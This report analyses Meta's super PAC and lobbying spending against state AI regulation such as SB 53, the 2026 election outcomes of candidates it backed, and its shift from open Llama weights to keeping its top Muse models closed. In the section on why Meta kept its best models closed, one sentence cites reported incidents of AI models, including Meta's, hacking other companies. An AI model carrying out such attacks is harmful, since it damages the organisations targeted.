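Meta told CalMatters that the money would help elect California candidates of either party who "support and defend the American tech industry." According to Fox Business, META California aimed to advance AI, let parents decide on their children's safety online, and promote American leadership in technology. Meta described ATEP in similar terms. In a statement to CIO Dive, it cited the more than 1,100 AI-related bills that state legislators had introduced in 2025 and the patchwork of laws they might create.

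Only a handful of those bills concerned frontier safety. Fox Business counted more than 50 AI bills in California alone that year, including SB 53. Meta's own explanation therefore describes a campaign against AI regulation in general, not just rules for the most powerful models.

The aim concerning parents has little to do with frontier models. Meta says on its political engagement page that it wants laws requiring app stores to verify users' ages and get a parent's approval before a child downloads an app. The duty to check ages would fall on app store operators, chiefly Apple and Google. TechCrunch's *Meta launches super PAC to fight AI regulation as state policies mount* mentioned ATEP's similar aim alongside the scrutiny Meta was facing over children's safety and its chatbots. A legislator who agreed with Meta about app stores could save it money and legal trouble even if there were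 no more frontier bills.

Meta has a related interest in who is liable for harm on social media. Its stated priorities include preserving Section 230, the federal law that protects online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. States cannot repeal that law, but they can create new grounds for suing platforms through rules on product design and children's accounts. Meta took in $201 billion in 2025, almost all of it from advertising on its social networks, so such rules threaten its existing business more directly than a requirement to publish a safety framework does.

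Data centers gave Meta another reason to spend. The company says it is investing hundreds of billions of dollars in AI and its infrastructure, and a state can delay those plans by pausing construction or raising the price of electricity. Johnson and Kimelman report that technology companies were also lobbying on about half a dozen data center bills in California. Anastasakos adds that Meta's super PACs were especially active in states considering AI legislation or a moratorium on data centers. Meta might have spent money in the states considering a moratorium even without any AI safety bill.

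Some of the spending had no visible connection to technology. META California gave $602,000 to the campaign for Proposition 1, a housing bond measure. That is more than the voter guide shows it spending directly on Becerra. OpenAI and Anthropic each gave $500,000 to the same campaign. Carpenters' unions and housing groups were also large donors, so the AI companies may have wanted goodwill with organizations that are influential in Sacramento. They may also have had a business reason, since high housing costs make it harder for companies in the state to hire.

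### Why the frontier share is unknowable

A campaign filing records who paid whom, how much and when. It does not have to include the reason for the spending, and a super PAC may not have a single reason. A legislator whom Meta helps elect will vote on frontier models, children's accounts, data centers, taxes and much else, so the cost of an advertisement for that candidate cannot be divided among the votes Meta hopes for.

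Lobbying reports name bills but usually do not say how much was spent on each one. LAist found that Google's report for the third quarter of 2024 listed more than 30 bills, along with the governor's office and several agencies, without breaking down the spending. A reader could tell that Google had lobbied on SB 1047, one of its priorities that summer, but not how much it had spent on the bill.

Meta may not have planned such a division either. In a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren about the tax treatment of research costs, Meta wrote that it "does not predetermine how much time to spend on particular issues." The company could still keep records of how its lobbyists spent their time, but it has not published any.

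OpenAI and Anthropic depended on frontier models for nearly all of their business, yet together they spent about $355,000 on lobbying in California in 2025, less than a tenth of what Meta spent. If frontier bills had been the main reason companies lobbied there, the two would probably have spent more. This suggests that much of Meta's lobbying concerned its other businesses. The comparison is weak evidence, however, because Meta is far richer and had been lobbying in Sacramento for 15 years, while OpenAI started in 2024 and Anthropic first reported lobbying costs in 2025.

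Timing is equally uncertain evidence of the money's purpose. Bowden (2025) noted in *Meta Launches Super PAC to Influence AI Regulation* that ATEP's launch coincided with a rise in bills like SB 53. ATEP appeared ten days after the legislature passed SB 53 and six days before Newsom signed it. But both committees were preparing for the 2026 elections, which came too late to change who voted on SB 53 in 2025. The money could have affected that bill only as a warning to legislators who expected to run again. It was better suited to influencing later AI bills.

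The filings therefore support only the broad conclusion that frontier safety bills were among Meta's reasons for spending. The company named AI regulation as a target, and these bills are a prominent form of it. Opposition to them could account for a small part of the $65 million or most of it.

### Influence without a bargain

Catherine Bracy, who founded TechEquity, a nonprofit that supports AI regulation, thinks a super PAC can influence legislators before it spends anything. She told CalMatters that the money has "a chilling effect on all the other legislators", because they see the fund and worry about facing it in a future election. If she is right, the $25 million refunded to Meta may still have influenced legislators, who knew about it for months before it was returned. That influence would be very hard to detect, because a legislator who quietly decides against sponsoring a bill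 leaves no record.

Jeremy Mack, who runs the Phoenix Project, a group that monitors political money in the Bay Area, described the spending as an economic calculation, saying it is cheaper "to buy out the politicians" than to fight opponents who are already in office. This is plausible because Meta's original $65 million was about 0.03 percent of its 2025 revenue, so even a small chance of avoiding an expensive law could make the spending worthwhile. But Meta could also benefit without buying anyone, by helping candidates who already agreed with it.

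Campaign Legal Center, which favors stricter limits on political money, argues in *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) that a super PAC can determine who is able to mount a viable campaign. In its view, this does harm even if every candidate is sincere, because a few wealthy donors narrow voters' choices. The organization estimates that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to industry groups before the 2026 midterms. The donors it names include OpenAI, Anthropic and several investors but not Meta, so adding Meta's spending to that total would require checking for overlap.

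The industry replies that it is advocating for itself like any other interest group. That fairly describes its methods in California, where unions, doctors and oil companies fund the same kinds of committees. Meta also has a written rule that it makes no campaign contribution "with the expectation that Meta will receive something in return." The rule bars an explicit exchange of money for votes, and none of the critics has produced evidence of one. It still allows Meta to choose candidates for their views, which the company openly says it does. Meta and its critics mainly disagree about whether a company should be able to do this on such a scale.

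Unlike most corporate donors, Meta is controlled by its founder and chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, whose special shares give him a majority of the votes. Datamation's *Meta Launches AI Super PAC to Fight Regulation Laws* (2025) concluded that he had "essentially created a personal political war chest." Particle.news' *Meta's California Super PAC Poised for Massive Independent Spending Under Zuckerberg's Control*, a summary of other outlets' reporting, attributes a similar view to campaign finance experts.

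On paper, Meta's head of global policy oversees its political spending, and a committee of independent directors supervises the policy on contributions. Meta says its executives' personal preferences do not influence what it gives. These arrangements may work as described, but Zuckerberg has enough votes to decide who sits on the board, so the directors could not easily resist him. Other shareholders who disliked the spending could complain or sell their shares, but they could not outvote him.

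Because of his control, Meta's political spending could change quickly if he changed his mind about what the company needed from state governments. That control does not show that he chose the candidates or ordered the refunds, and no published document records his part in either decision.

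## Election results and what they show about the spending

Meta's committee for Democrats backed four candidates in Illinois, and three of them lost their primaries in March 2026. In California that November, almost all of the legislative candidates backed by committees that Meta and other technology donors had funded won their races. Both results reflect the committees' choice of candidates as well as any effect of the spending.

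### Illinois and Texas

Making Our Tomorrow, the committee for Democrats, spent about $750,000 on four Illinois legislative primaries, according to IPM Newsroom's *Super PAC scorecard*. Paul Kendrick won the nomination for a Chicago seat. Aja Kearney, Adam Braun and incumbent Jamie Andrade lost. The committee reported spending slightly less, $694,332, by the end of March, perhaps because it had not yet paid for some of the advertising it had ordered.

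Andrade, Kearney and Braun lost despite support from both Meta and the betting companies DraftKings and FanDuel. The betting companies' super PAC, which wanted to stop cities from taxing sports betting, spent more than $2.5 million on ten legislative races in the Chicago area. It had a better record than Meta because its other seven candidates, whom Meta had not supported, all won. At least four of those seven were incumbents.

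Texas had held its primaries two weeks earlier, on March 3. Meta operated there through Forge the Future Project, its committee for Republicans, which had spent a total of $1.36 million by the end of March. That total does not separate spending by state or candidate, so it cannot be compared with the Illinois results.

### The June primary in California

In a California primary, the two candidates with the most votes advance to the November general election regardless of party, so two Democrats can face each other. CalMatters' *Big Tech and Big Business are spending millions to block progressives* (2026) found that outside groups were concentrating on races between two Democrats in safely Democratic districts, and on closely divided districts where a Democrat faced a Republican.

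Much of Meta's legislative spending went through California Leads, the committee it funds with Google. *The Astroturf Network Goes Statewide* (Firstenberg, 2026) names three of the committee's Assembly candidates: Mark Pulido of Cerritos, David Penaloza of Santa Ana and Andrae Gonzales of Bakersfield. All three are local officials with no background in technology. Firstenberg wrote the report for the Phoenix Project, which is critical of the industry's spending.

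Pulido's race, in Assembly District 67, is the best evidence that outside money changed a result. His main Democratic rival was Ada Briceño, a labor leader endorsed by the state Democratic Party and Senator Bernie Sanders. Her internal polling in April showed her solidly ahead of him. Wolffe (2026) reports in *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires' spending in down-ballot races* that interest groups spent $9.2 million attacking her and promoting Pulido between April 9 and the June 2 primary. Most of the money came from Airbnb, Meta, Google and the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen. Two cardrooms spent $500,000 to help Briceño. Pulido advanced, and Briceño told Wolffe this was "because of the $10 million that was spent against me."

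She may be right, because a lead that disappears during a burst of spending is better evidence of the spending's effect than a win alone, although a campaign's own poll can be too optimistic and many voters decide late. Meta's part in the result is harder to establish. *Tech Billionaires Have Poured Historic Sums Into California Races* (Greene, 2026) puts California Leads' support for Pulido at almost $250,000. Firstenberg gives more than $1.25 million, but does not clearly attribute all of it to California Leads. The committee's share of the $9.2 million would be about 3 percent using the first figure and 14 percent using the second, and Google paid for part of that share.

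Penaloza's race, in District 68, was closer. Firstenberg reports that California Leads spent more than $820,000 on him and that his rival Jessie Lopez, a Santa Ana councilwoman, lost by fewer than 1,000 votes. Grow California, a committee that Larsen funds with the investor Tim Draper, spent more than $1.1 million on advertisements against her. Unions also spent heavily. FPPC (2026) lists $2.46 million from the top contributors to a committee supporting Lopez, against $1.15 million for one supporting Penaloza. Those lists omit what California Leads and Grow California spent directly, so they do not show which side spent more. The margin was small enough that the advertisements, or many other factors, could have decided the race.

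Briceño and Lopez both called for regulating AI, but the advertisements for their opponents avoided the subject and featured local workers, so neither race was a referendum on AI. California Leads and Grow California both describe themselves as a counterweight to unions, according to Wolffe (2026) in *California's legislative races put tech-backed Democrats and Republican gains to the test*. Briceño and Lopez were labor organizers, and the groups may have opposed them for that reason alone. Larsen also helped fund a super PAC supporting the congressional campaign of Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, so he evidently did not require candidates to oppose frontier AI bills.

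Early verdicts on the primary varied because commentators looked at different races. Smith (2026), in *Tech Bet Big on California — and Voters Shrugged*, called Big Tech a clear loser two days after the vote. Matt Mahan, the San Jose mayor favored by many technology executives, had received about 4 percent of the vote in the primary for governor. By Firstenberg's count, he had more than $13 million in direct contributions and $21 million in independent support. Madden (2026), in *Silicon Valley spent big in California's primary election*, called the outcome a "mixed verdict" later that month because the industry's advocates could point to legislative victories. Eleven of the 12 legislative candidates backed by California Leads and Grow California advanced.

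### The November results

By the November election, California Leads had spent $17 million on legislative races and Grow California had spent $24 million, Wolffe reported afterward. Together they accounted for 30 percent of all independent expenditures on those races. Meta and Google had originally given California Leads $5 million each, so the committee must have raised more in 2026 to cover its spending.

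Almost all of the candidates the new tech-backed committees favored won. Wolffe (2026), in *Big Tech spending reshapes California Legislature in 2026 election*, counts at least nine business-backed Democrats headed to the Capitol, including Pulido. The wider industry and its allies supported these candidates, so the nine wins should not all be credited to Meta. Another winner, Fresno councilmember Annalisa Perea, has a more direct connection to the company. Wolffe reports that a Meta-funded committee supported her campaign.

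Political analysts told KQED that the committees had won mostly by backing Democrats in safe Democratic districts (*Across California, Big Tech Spending Led to Election Wins*). If such a candidate faced a Republican in November, the June primary had effectively decided the race, so the November win gives almost no further evidence about the effect of the spending.

In one November race, industry spending clearly failed, though the money was not Meta's. Jackie Elward, a progressive city councilmember from Rohnert Park, won Assembly District 12 even though a super PAC funded by two Silicon Valley billionaires had spent nearly $4 million backing her Democratic opponent. She made the outside money a central issue, but she also had well-funded allies. The FPPC lists $1.58 million from the top contributors to outside committees supporting her. Briceño had tried to warn voters about similar spending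 and lost, so publicity about donors does not reliably defeat the candidates they back.

### Xavier Becerra's campaign for governor

In the governor's race, Meta supported Xavier Becerra, a former state attorney general and federal health secretary. Estimates of META California's support range from $478,572 to roughly $1.2 million, with the higher figure coming from Anastasakos. El Reportero (2026) reported in June that Meta had given roughly $1 million to groups supporting Becerra.

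By any of these figures, Meta was a minor backer, and the campaign for Becerra would have been well financed without it. El Reportero put spending by a coalition of doctors, contractors and unions at more than $13 million. Airbnb gave about as much as Meta, and Chevron, McDonald's and the dialysis company DaVita each gave $500,000.

He finished first in the primary with 28.1 percent of the vote, ahead of the Republican Steve Hilton with 24.7 percent, according to *California Election Results 2026* (2026). Tom Steyer, a billionaire Democrat, was third in the early returns that CalMatters (2026) reported. The primary was a poor test of Meta's influence because Meta made one of its gifts only days beforehand, when polls already showed who was likely to advance. The contest with Hilton was an even poorer test because no Republican had won statewide office in California since 2006.

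The amount spent on a candidate is a poor guide to the result on its own. Mahan's supporters spent more than $34 million backing him, and he won about 4 percent of the vote. Meta spent a small fraction of that on Becerra, who came first.

| Candidate and race | Support from Meta-funded committees | AI in the campaign | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Paul Kendrick**, Illinois legislature | Part of about $750,000 | Not reported | Won primary |
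| **Jamie Andrade**, Illinois legislature | Part of the same sum | Not reported | Incumbent, lost primary |
| **Aja Kearney**, Illinois legislature | Part of the same sum | Not reported | Lost primary |
| **Adam Braun**, Illinois legislature | Part of the same sum | Not reported | Lost primary |
| **Mark Pulido**, Assembly District 67 | Almost $250,000, or possibly over $1.25 million | Ads avoided AI; Briceño wanted to regulate it | Elected |
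| **David Penaloza**, Assembly District 68 | Over $820,000 | Ads avoided AI; Lopez wanted to regulate it | Advanced in June |
| **Andrae Gonzales**, Assembly, Bakersfield | Over $1.66 million | Ads avoided AI | One of 12 candidates, of whom 11 advanced in June |
| **Annalisa Perea**, Assembly, Fresno | Not reported | Not reported | Elected |
| **Xavier Becerra**, governor | $478,572 to about $1.2 million | Not reported | First in June primary |

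### Why a win rate is weak evidence

Meta has said that it favors incumbents and candidates for open seats. In the Assembly, 67 of the 80 members were running again in 2026, and state legislators who seek reelection typically win more than 90% of the time. A committee that backed ten incumbents at random could therefore expect about nine to win, even if its advertisements had no effect.

Open seats are less predictable, but a committee can still choose the favorite. On primary day, *Democrats Annalisa Perea and Deborah Klein Lopez Frontrunners* (2026) described Perea as a frontrunner for an open seat. Her victory was to be expected with or without Meta's help. Backing a likely winner is not improper and may be a sensible way to build a relationship, but it makes the committee's effect on voters look larger than it was.

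Losses are just as hard to interpret. Andrade might have lost by more without Meta's support, and a committee that deliberately entered close races would lose many of them even if its money helped every candidate. Measuring the effect of the spending requires comparing the results with what would have happened without it, which election returns don't show.

### Experiments on persuading voters

Researchers can get closer to that comparison by randomly choosing which voters a campaign contacts. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine of their own. They estimated that the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on whom people voted for in general elections was zero. Campaigns did persuade some voters in primaries and ballot measure contests, where voters can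 rely less on party labels.

A November race between a Democrat and a Republican in a safe district resembles the elections in which Kalla and Broockman found no effect from advertising. The Illinois primaries and the California contests between two Democrats are more like the exceptions to that finding. Advertising could therefore have mattered more in June than in November, and more for Pulido than for a Democrat whose only serious opponent was a Republican.

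In *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (2011), Alan Gerber and colleagues studied about $2 million of television and radio advertising for the Texas governor early in his 2006 reelection campaign. They randomly varied when the television ads started and how many ran in each market, and polled about 1,000 voters a day. Support for the governor rose substantially, but most of the gain disappeared within about a week. Advertising that continues until election day, as it did in Pulido's race, has a better chance of affecting votes than an early campaign that stops.

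*The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw, 2022) compares neighboring counties that received different amounts of advertising between 2000 and 2018 because they were in different television markets. It finds that advertising had much larger effects in lower-level races than in presidential ones. The study covers offices such as governor, attorney general and state treasurer, but not state legislators. The result probably extends to Assembly candidates, who are even less familiar to most voters.

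The scale of the California spending is another reason to apply the experiments cautiously. An Assembly district has roughly 490,000 residents, so $9.2 million comes to about $19 per resident, and much more per primary voter. Many of the field experiments measured the effect of a phone call, a visit or a few pieces of mail. An average effect of zero from such contact does not rule out an effect from eight weeks of saturation advertising about two little-known candidates.

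Thad Kousser, a political scientist at the University of California San Diego, told Greene that money does not let candidates "short circuit" the usual work of building a record and becoming known. Neil Malhotra of Stanford thinks visible ties to technology companies can even hurt a candidate, because voters in both parties distrust the industry. Both observations fit the decision to back local officials with advertisements that did not mention AI. They would also help explain why the industry did badly with Mahan but well in legislative races.

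### Donations and access to legislators

Political donations can benefit a company without changing an election result if they make legislators more willing to listen. Kalla and Broockman tested this in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016). A political organization asked 191 congressional offices for meetings with local members who had donated to campaigns, and randomly chose which offices to tell that the attendees were donors. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often in the offices that were told.

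This is strong evidence that knowing about donations can lead an office to grant more access, because chance alone determined which offices knew. It applies best to Meta's direct gifts to 20 California legislators and less well to META California's independent spending, though a legislator can easily find out who paid for a helpful advertisement.

Meta would probably get meetings anyway, because it is a major California employer with its own lobbyists, while the people in the experiment were ordinary constituents asking to meet federal officials. State legislators have smaller staffs, which might make them easier to reach or more dependent on lobbyists for information. The experiment measured only who attended the meetings, not whether anyone changed a vote.

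In *Quid Pro Quo? Corporate Returns to Campaign Contributions* (2020), Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch found no evidence that a company's market value rose when its favored candidate won. They compared companies whose candidates narrowly won with companies whose candidates narrowly lost, which is a fair comparison because small accidents often decide close elections. But the donations they studied were subject to legal limits, and a change in one state's AI law might matter a great deal to Meta's policy staff while barely affecting the share price of such a large company. Their result weakens the idea that corporate donations routinely buy large favors, but it doesn't rule out smaller ones.

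### Whether a large fund deters legislators

Meta's fund could have the "chilling effect" that Catherine Bracy claims it has even if the candidates it backs lose. A legislator who expected the fund to oppose them might vote against a bill, weaken it or never introduce it. Sean McMorris of Common Cause California, a government transparency group, similarly told CalMatters that wealthy interests are "to some degree, buying influence" even when they lose.

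The fear would be reasonable, since Briceño's experience shows that millions of dollars can arrive in a single Assembly race within two months. Josh Lowenthal, a Democratic member of the Assembly, said that the new spending by wealthy Californians scared him, according to Politico. But he said so at an event promoting children's online safety, an issue on which he was willing to confront technology companies in public, so his remark isn't evidence that fear changed what he did.

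Recorded votes show no obvious retreat by legislators. The state Senate gave final approval to SB 53 a few weeks after Meta announced META California, by the same 21-vote margin as SB 1047 a year earlier. But SB 53 was milder and should have been easier to support, so the equal margins could hide senators who would have opposed an equally strict bill out of fear of Meta's spending. That fear could also have contributed to the late amendments that weakened SB 53, but legislators often amend bills to satisfy opponents anyway.

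California's election calendar allows a better test of whether the fund deterred legislators. All 80 Assembly seats were up in 2026, but only 20 of the 40 Senate seats were. If the fund had a deterrent effect, legislators who faced voters in 2026 should have become more cautious about AI bills after August 2025 than senators who did not, and more cautious than members who were leaving office because of term limits. A researcher would need to compare members of the same party with similar voting records, and look at sponsorship and amendments as well as final votes. Finding bills that legislators never introduced would still require interviews with them and their staff, or drafts and messages that mention Meta's money.

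According to Keith, Doug Fiefia withdrew his AI transparency bill in Utah in 2026. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* reported that the White House had pressed him to drop it, so the withdrawal is not clear evidence that political spending deterred him. Fiefia then attacked AI super PACs in his campaign for the state Senate, won, and said he would continue working on AI policy.

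In New York, Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act, lost a congressional primary after Leading the Future made him its main target. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also sponsored the act and supported a pause in building data centers, so the result was not a clear victory for the industry. Nathan Calvin, now at the advocacy group Encode AI, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin has an interest in that interpretation because his group supports AI safety laws.

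Meta did not fund Leading the Future, so the Bores race is only indirect evidence about Meta's own committees. Reporters are most likely to cover candidates who defied AI money, and an article about resistance would not include a legislator who quietly avoided the subject.

The refunds to Meta also don't yet show whether its spending deters legislators. The New York Times reported them in October 2026, after California's legislative session had ended on August 31, so they became widely known too late to make legislators bolder that year. If Pulido, Perea and other new members side with Meta on AI bills in the next session, the most likely explanation will be that Meta's committees chose candidates who already agreed with it. A change in how members vote on AI bills would be better evidence of deterrence if those members had supported SB 53 and expected to run again.

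## Meta's release of model weights from Llama to Muse

In his 2024 letter, Sherman treated SB 1047 as a risk to models like Llama. The bill never took effect, and Meta has since decided several times whether to publish a new model's weights. Those decisions show how firmly the company held to open release when no state law prevented it.

### Llama and its licenses

Meta offered the first Llama in February 2023 to researchers who applied for it, under a noncommercial license. Within about a week, someone had posted the weights online. Meta opened Llama 2 to businesses that July, then published the weights for Llama 3 in 2024 and Llama 4 in April 2025. Alongside Llama 4, it previewed Behemoth, a much larger model that was still in training, but did not release it.

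Starting with Llama 2, Meta's licenses required any company that had more than 700 million monthly users when a model came out to get Meta's permission to use it, which Meta could refuse. Llama 2's license also barred developers from using its output to improve other language models. Meta dropped that ban with Llama 3.1, but required developers who used the output this way to start their model's name with "Llama". A separate policy prohibited uses such as weapons development. The version attached to Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024), released four days before Newsom vetoed SB 1047, also withheld the image-reading models from companies based in the European Union.

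Meta calls its models open source, but many people call Llama open-weight instead, partly because of these conditions. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition, does not accept licenses that exclude particular users or uses. Meta also did not publish the training data, so outsiders could modify a Llama model but not rebuild it. TechCentral.ie's *Zuckerberg puts quest for superintelligence at centre of personal vision* (2026) also distinguishes downloadable weights from "truly open source software".

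The restrictions barely weaken Sherman's argument about startups, since no startup has 700 million users. But they kept Meta's largest rivals from using Llama freely while Meta defended openness in general.

### Zuckerberg's statements on openness

On July 23, 2024, four weeks after Sherman's letter, Meta published Llama 3.1 405B, then its largest open model. Mark Zuckerberg explained the policy the same day in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024). He wrote that open release would keep power from being "concentrated in the hands of a small number of companies" and let developers adapt a model to their own data without sending that data to a supplier. Like the AI Alliance, he thought outside scrutiny made open models safer, and he added that hostile governments would probably steal closed weights anyway.

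Zuckerberg spoke openly about how releasing model weights benefited Meta. *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple's 'Constrained' Platform Is the 'Major Reason' He's Pushing* (Shibu, 2024) reported that building apps on Apple's closed platform was a "major reason" for his views. He did not want Meta to depend on a competitor's AI as it had depended on Apple. Meta did not sell access to its models, so giving them away cost it no revenue. He also argued that competition was so close that publishing any one model gave up no great advantage.

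Those last two reasons could stop applying, and Zuckerberg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2024 that he had not committed to publishing everything.

Zuckerberg's tone changed on July 30, 2025. In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that the company would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*, took this as a possible sign that Meta would scale back its open releases. Four months earlier, Meta had devoted most of its submission to the White House to defending open models. Zuckerberg attributed his caution to the technology, though two state bills were also pending. SB 53 was before the California legislature without a release ban, while the RAISE Act, which still had one, had passed in New York and was awaiting the governor's decision.

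### Which Muse models Meta published

Meta's next family of models, Muse, came from a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta announced Muse Spark in *Introducing Muse Spark*, dated April 8, 2026. The model was proprietary, although Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) noted Zuckerberg's promise that the family would include "new open source models". DeepLearning.AI's *Life After Llama* described the launch as a pivot away from open weights.

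Meta partly reversed course in August. It launched Muse Spark 1.2 with closed weights and five days later, on August 10, promised to publish them, according to *Meta Reopens Its Models* (Patience, 2026). The same day, it released Muse Glimmer, a much smaller model with 30 billion parameters, distilled from Muse by training on its output. Glimmer uses Apache 2.0, a standard open-source license that sets no limit on a user's size or revenue. In *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) welcomed the license as "a step up from the janky Llama licenses of old".

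Meta's most capable models are still closed. According to Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026), dated October 12, the company offers the model through its paid developer service and its coding tool, and offers a stronger version, Muse Wonder Full, to subscribers of the coding tool. *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta had not said that day whether it would publish the weights. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, later told Bloomberg that the company generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*).

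Three days after launching Muse Wonder, Meta published the weights it had promised in August. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies the release as the older Muse Spark 1.2. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says the model has 816 billion parameters, with 42 billion active at a time. Meta said it was sharing the work because it wanted "everyone to have access to the best models", which is hard to reconcile with its decision on Muse Wonder.

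| Date | Model | Weights | State bills at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **July 2023** | Llama 2 | Published, with limits | SB 1047 not yet introduced |
| **July 2024** | Llama 3.1 405B | Published, with limits | SB 1047 before the legislature |
| **April 2025** | Llama 4 | Two models published, with limits | SB 53 before the legislature |
| **April 2026** | Muse Spark | Closed | SB 53 in force; New York had just dropped its release ban |
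| **August 2026** | Muse Glimmer | Published under Apache 2.0 | SB 53 in force |
| **September 2026** | Muse Spark 1.3 | Closed at launch | SB 53 in force |
| **October 12, 2026** | Muse Wonder | Closed | SB 53 in force |
| **October 15, 2026** | Muse Spark Open | Published, with limits | SB 53 in force |

The license for Muse Spark Open resembles Llama's but also restricts smaller companies. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) reports that a company earning more than $20 million a month across its whole business needs a separate agreement with Meta to use the model in a product. Products must display "Built with Muse", and the terms also cover the model's output and modified versions. Internal use is free. The revenue limit equals $240 million a year, less than half the $500 million at which SB 53's heavier duties begin. A company earning $300 million a year could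 be too small for most of California's requirements and still need an agreement with Meta.

### Why Meta kept its best models closed

The timing suggests that state law did not drive Meta's retreat from releasing weights. Meta released its largest Llama during the fight over SB 1047, although this is weak evidence because the model fell below the bill's computing threshold. Later events are stronger evidence. On March 27, 2026, Governor Hochul signed the amendments that removed New York's release ban, and Meta launched its first closed flagship twelve days later. It then resumed publishing weights. SB 53 was in force throughout 2026, so it cannot by itself explain why Meta released the weights of some models that year and withheld others.

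Meta may have decided not to release Muse Spark's weights in 2025, when the RAISE Act's original ban could still have become law. If the ban influenced that decision, Meta passed up several chances to say so. In a passage on what holds back American open models in Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg complains about restrictions on training data and attempts to discourage distillation, but names no state AI law. Meta was funding a campaign against state AI rules at the time, and a model kept closed by such rules would have been a very useful example. Meta had also openly blamed regulation in 2024, when it cited Europe's unpredictable rules as its reason for withholding multimodal models there.

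European law may also have given Meta a small reason to release model weights. The EU's AI Act exempts genuinely open models from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risks, and Constantin (2026) argued in *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* that this rewards opening a weaker model and keeping the best one private. The exemption could apply to Glimmer, but Muse Spark Open probably gains less from it because its license restricts commercial use.

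Competition and cost explain more of Meta's decision to withhold Muse Wonder's weights. In 2024 Zuckerberg could say that Meta did not sell access to its models. By October 2026 it did, and publishing the weights would have let hosting companies sell the same model without bearing the cost of training it. Zuckerberg had also stopped describing a technical lead as something Meta could safely give away. In the August essay he called even a two-month advantage "incredibly valuable". By then Meta had committed hundreds of billions of dollars to infrastructure, which gave it a strong reason to charge for its models.

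Meta trailed its competitors in April, so protecting a lead does not explain its decision. By Meta's own figures, the first Muse Spark ranked fourth on one index, with 52 points against 57 for the leaders. Llama had received what Ars Technica called a "middling reception", so Meta may have concluded that openness was not attracting enough users to justify the lost revenue. Zuckerberg wrote in August that Meta would resume open releases "now that Meta Superintelligence Labs are up and running", which implies that rebuilding the division had caused the pause.

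Safety is also a credible reason, since Meta cannot monitor or filter what people do with a downloaded copy. The company therefore gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training, and it advises users in the documentation to add their own guardrails. Lambert estimates that the training lowered the model's score on a benchmark index by about one point. The danger was already real by then. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (2026) mentions at least three incidents in which AI models, including Meta's, had hacked other companies. Meta's stated reason could be true even though it also suits the company's commercial interest.

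Ion Stoica predicted that SB 1047 would let foreign open models overtake American ones. Newsom vetoed the bill, and Chinese models pulled ahead anyway. Lambert counts more than 20 Chinese open models that would have outranked the best Western one in October 2026 if Meta and Reflection, an American startup, had not announced new open models that week. The bill might have made the gap wider had it become law.

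### Whether Meta's conduct weakens its argument

Meta's warning that a law would force it to keep its best models closed carries less weight now that it keeps them closed by choice. Sherman's objection made most sense for future models above SB 1047's computing threshold, which are the ones Meta now tends to withhold. Even Muse Spark Open was probably too small for the bill. Only its 42 billion active parameters count in the usual estimate of training computation, so it would have needed about 400 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP, about 25 times as many as Llama 3.1 405B. Later stages of training could add substantially to the computation, and Meta's announcement gives no total. But if the estimate is roughly right, SB 1047 would not have covered any of the models Meta has published since the veto, and would have left most of the openness Sherman defended intact.

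The harm he predicted for startups has also partly happened without the law. A startup that wants to use Muse Wonder has to rent it from Meta, and he said the bill would create this kind of dependence.

Some critics go further and accuse Zuckerberg of contradicting himself. He wrote in an August essay that the most dangerous scenario would be leading labs training powerful models and "keeping them for themselves", and Kitson contrasts similar remarks from a podcast with Meta's decision on Muse Wonder. The charge is only partly fair, because customers can use Muse Wonder and the passage most naturally reads as a warning about models that nobody outside the lab can use.

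None of this settles whether Sherman was right about the bill, because whether a developer can answer for modified copies it does not control is a question about the law that doesn't depend on who raises it. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face raised much the same problem in 2024 without a frontier model to protect. Reflection and the French company Mistral announced strong models in the same week as Muse Spark Open and planned to publish the weights. A release ban could matter far more to a small company built around open models than to Meta. In the Inquirer's article, Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, called Zuckerberg "annoyingly out of touch on his best day" but agreed with him about the importance of open-source AI.

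Sherman predicted in the letter that liability would decide whether companies like his own published their models, but he offered little evidence beyond Meta's word. Meta has since withheld several models without facing that liability, so his prediction deserves less weight than it seemed to deserve in 2024, though the letter's legal argument deserves about as much weight as before.

The release record is not proof that Sherman was insincere. When he wrote, Meta was publishing its best models and did not sell access to them, and a company can change its mind when its business changes. The record is also weak evidence of whether Meta now cares more about revenue or safety, because either motive would lead it to keep its newest model closed and publish an older one. Meta released the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 ten weeks after launching it, when it had two stronger products to sell and had completed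 the extra safety training, which is consistent with both motives.

Meta's handling of Muse Wonder after replacing it may be a better test of whether the company withholds weights for safety or commercial reasons. If rivals have released the weights of equally capable models by then and Meta still withholds Muse Wonder's, citing specific dangers that its tests found, safety will be the more convincing explanation. If Meta releases the weights as soon as the model stops earning much, the commercial explanation will look stronger.

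## Meta's safety commitments compared with its opposition to the bills

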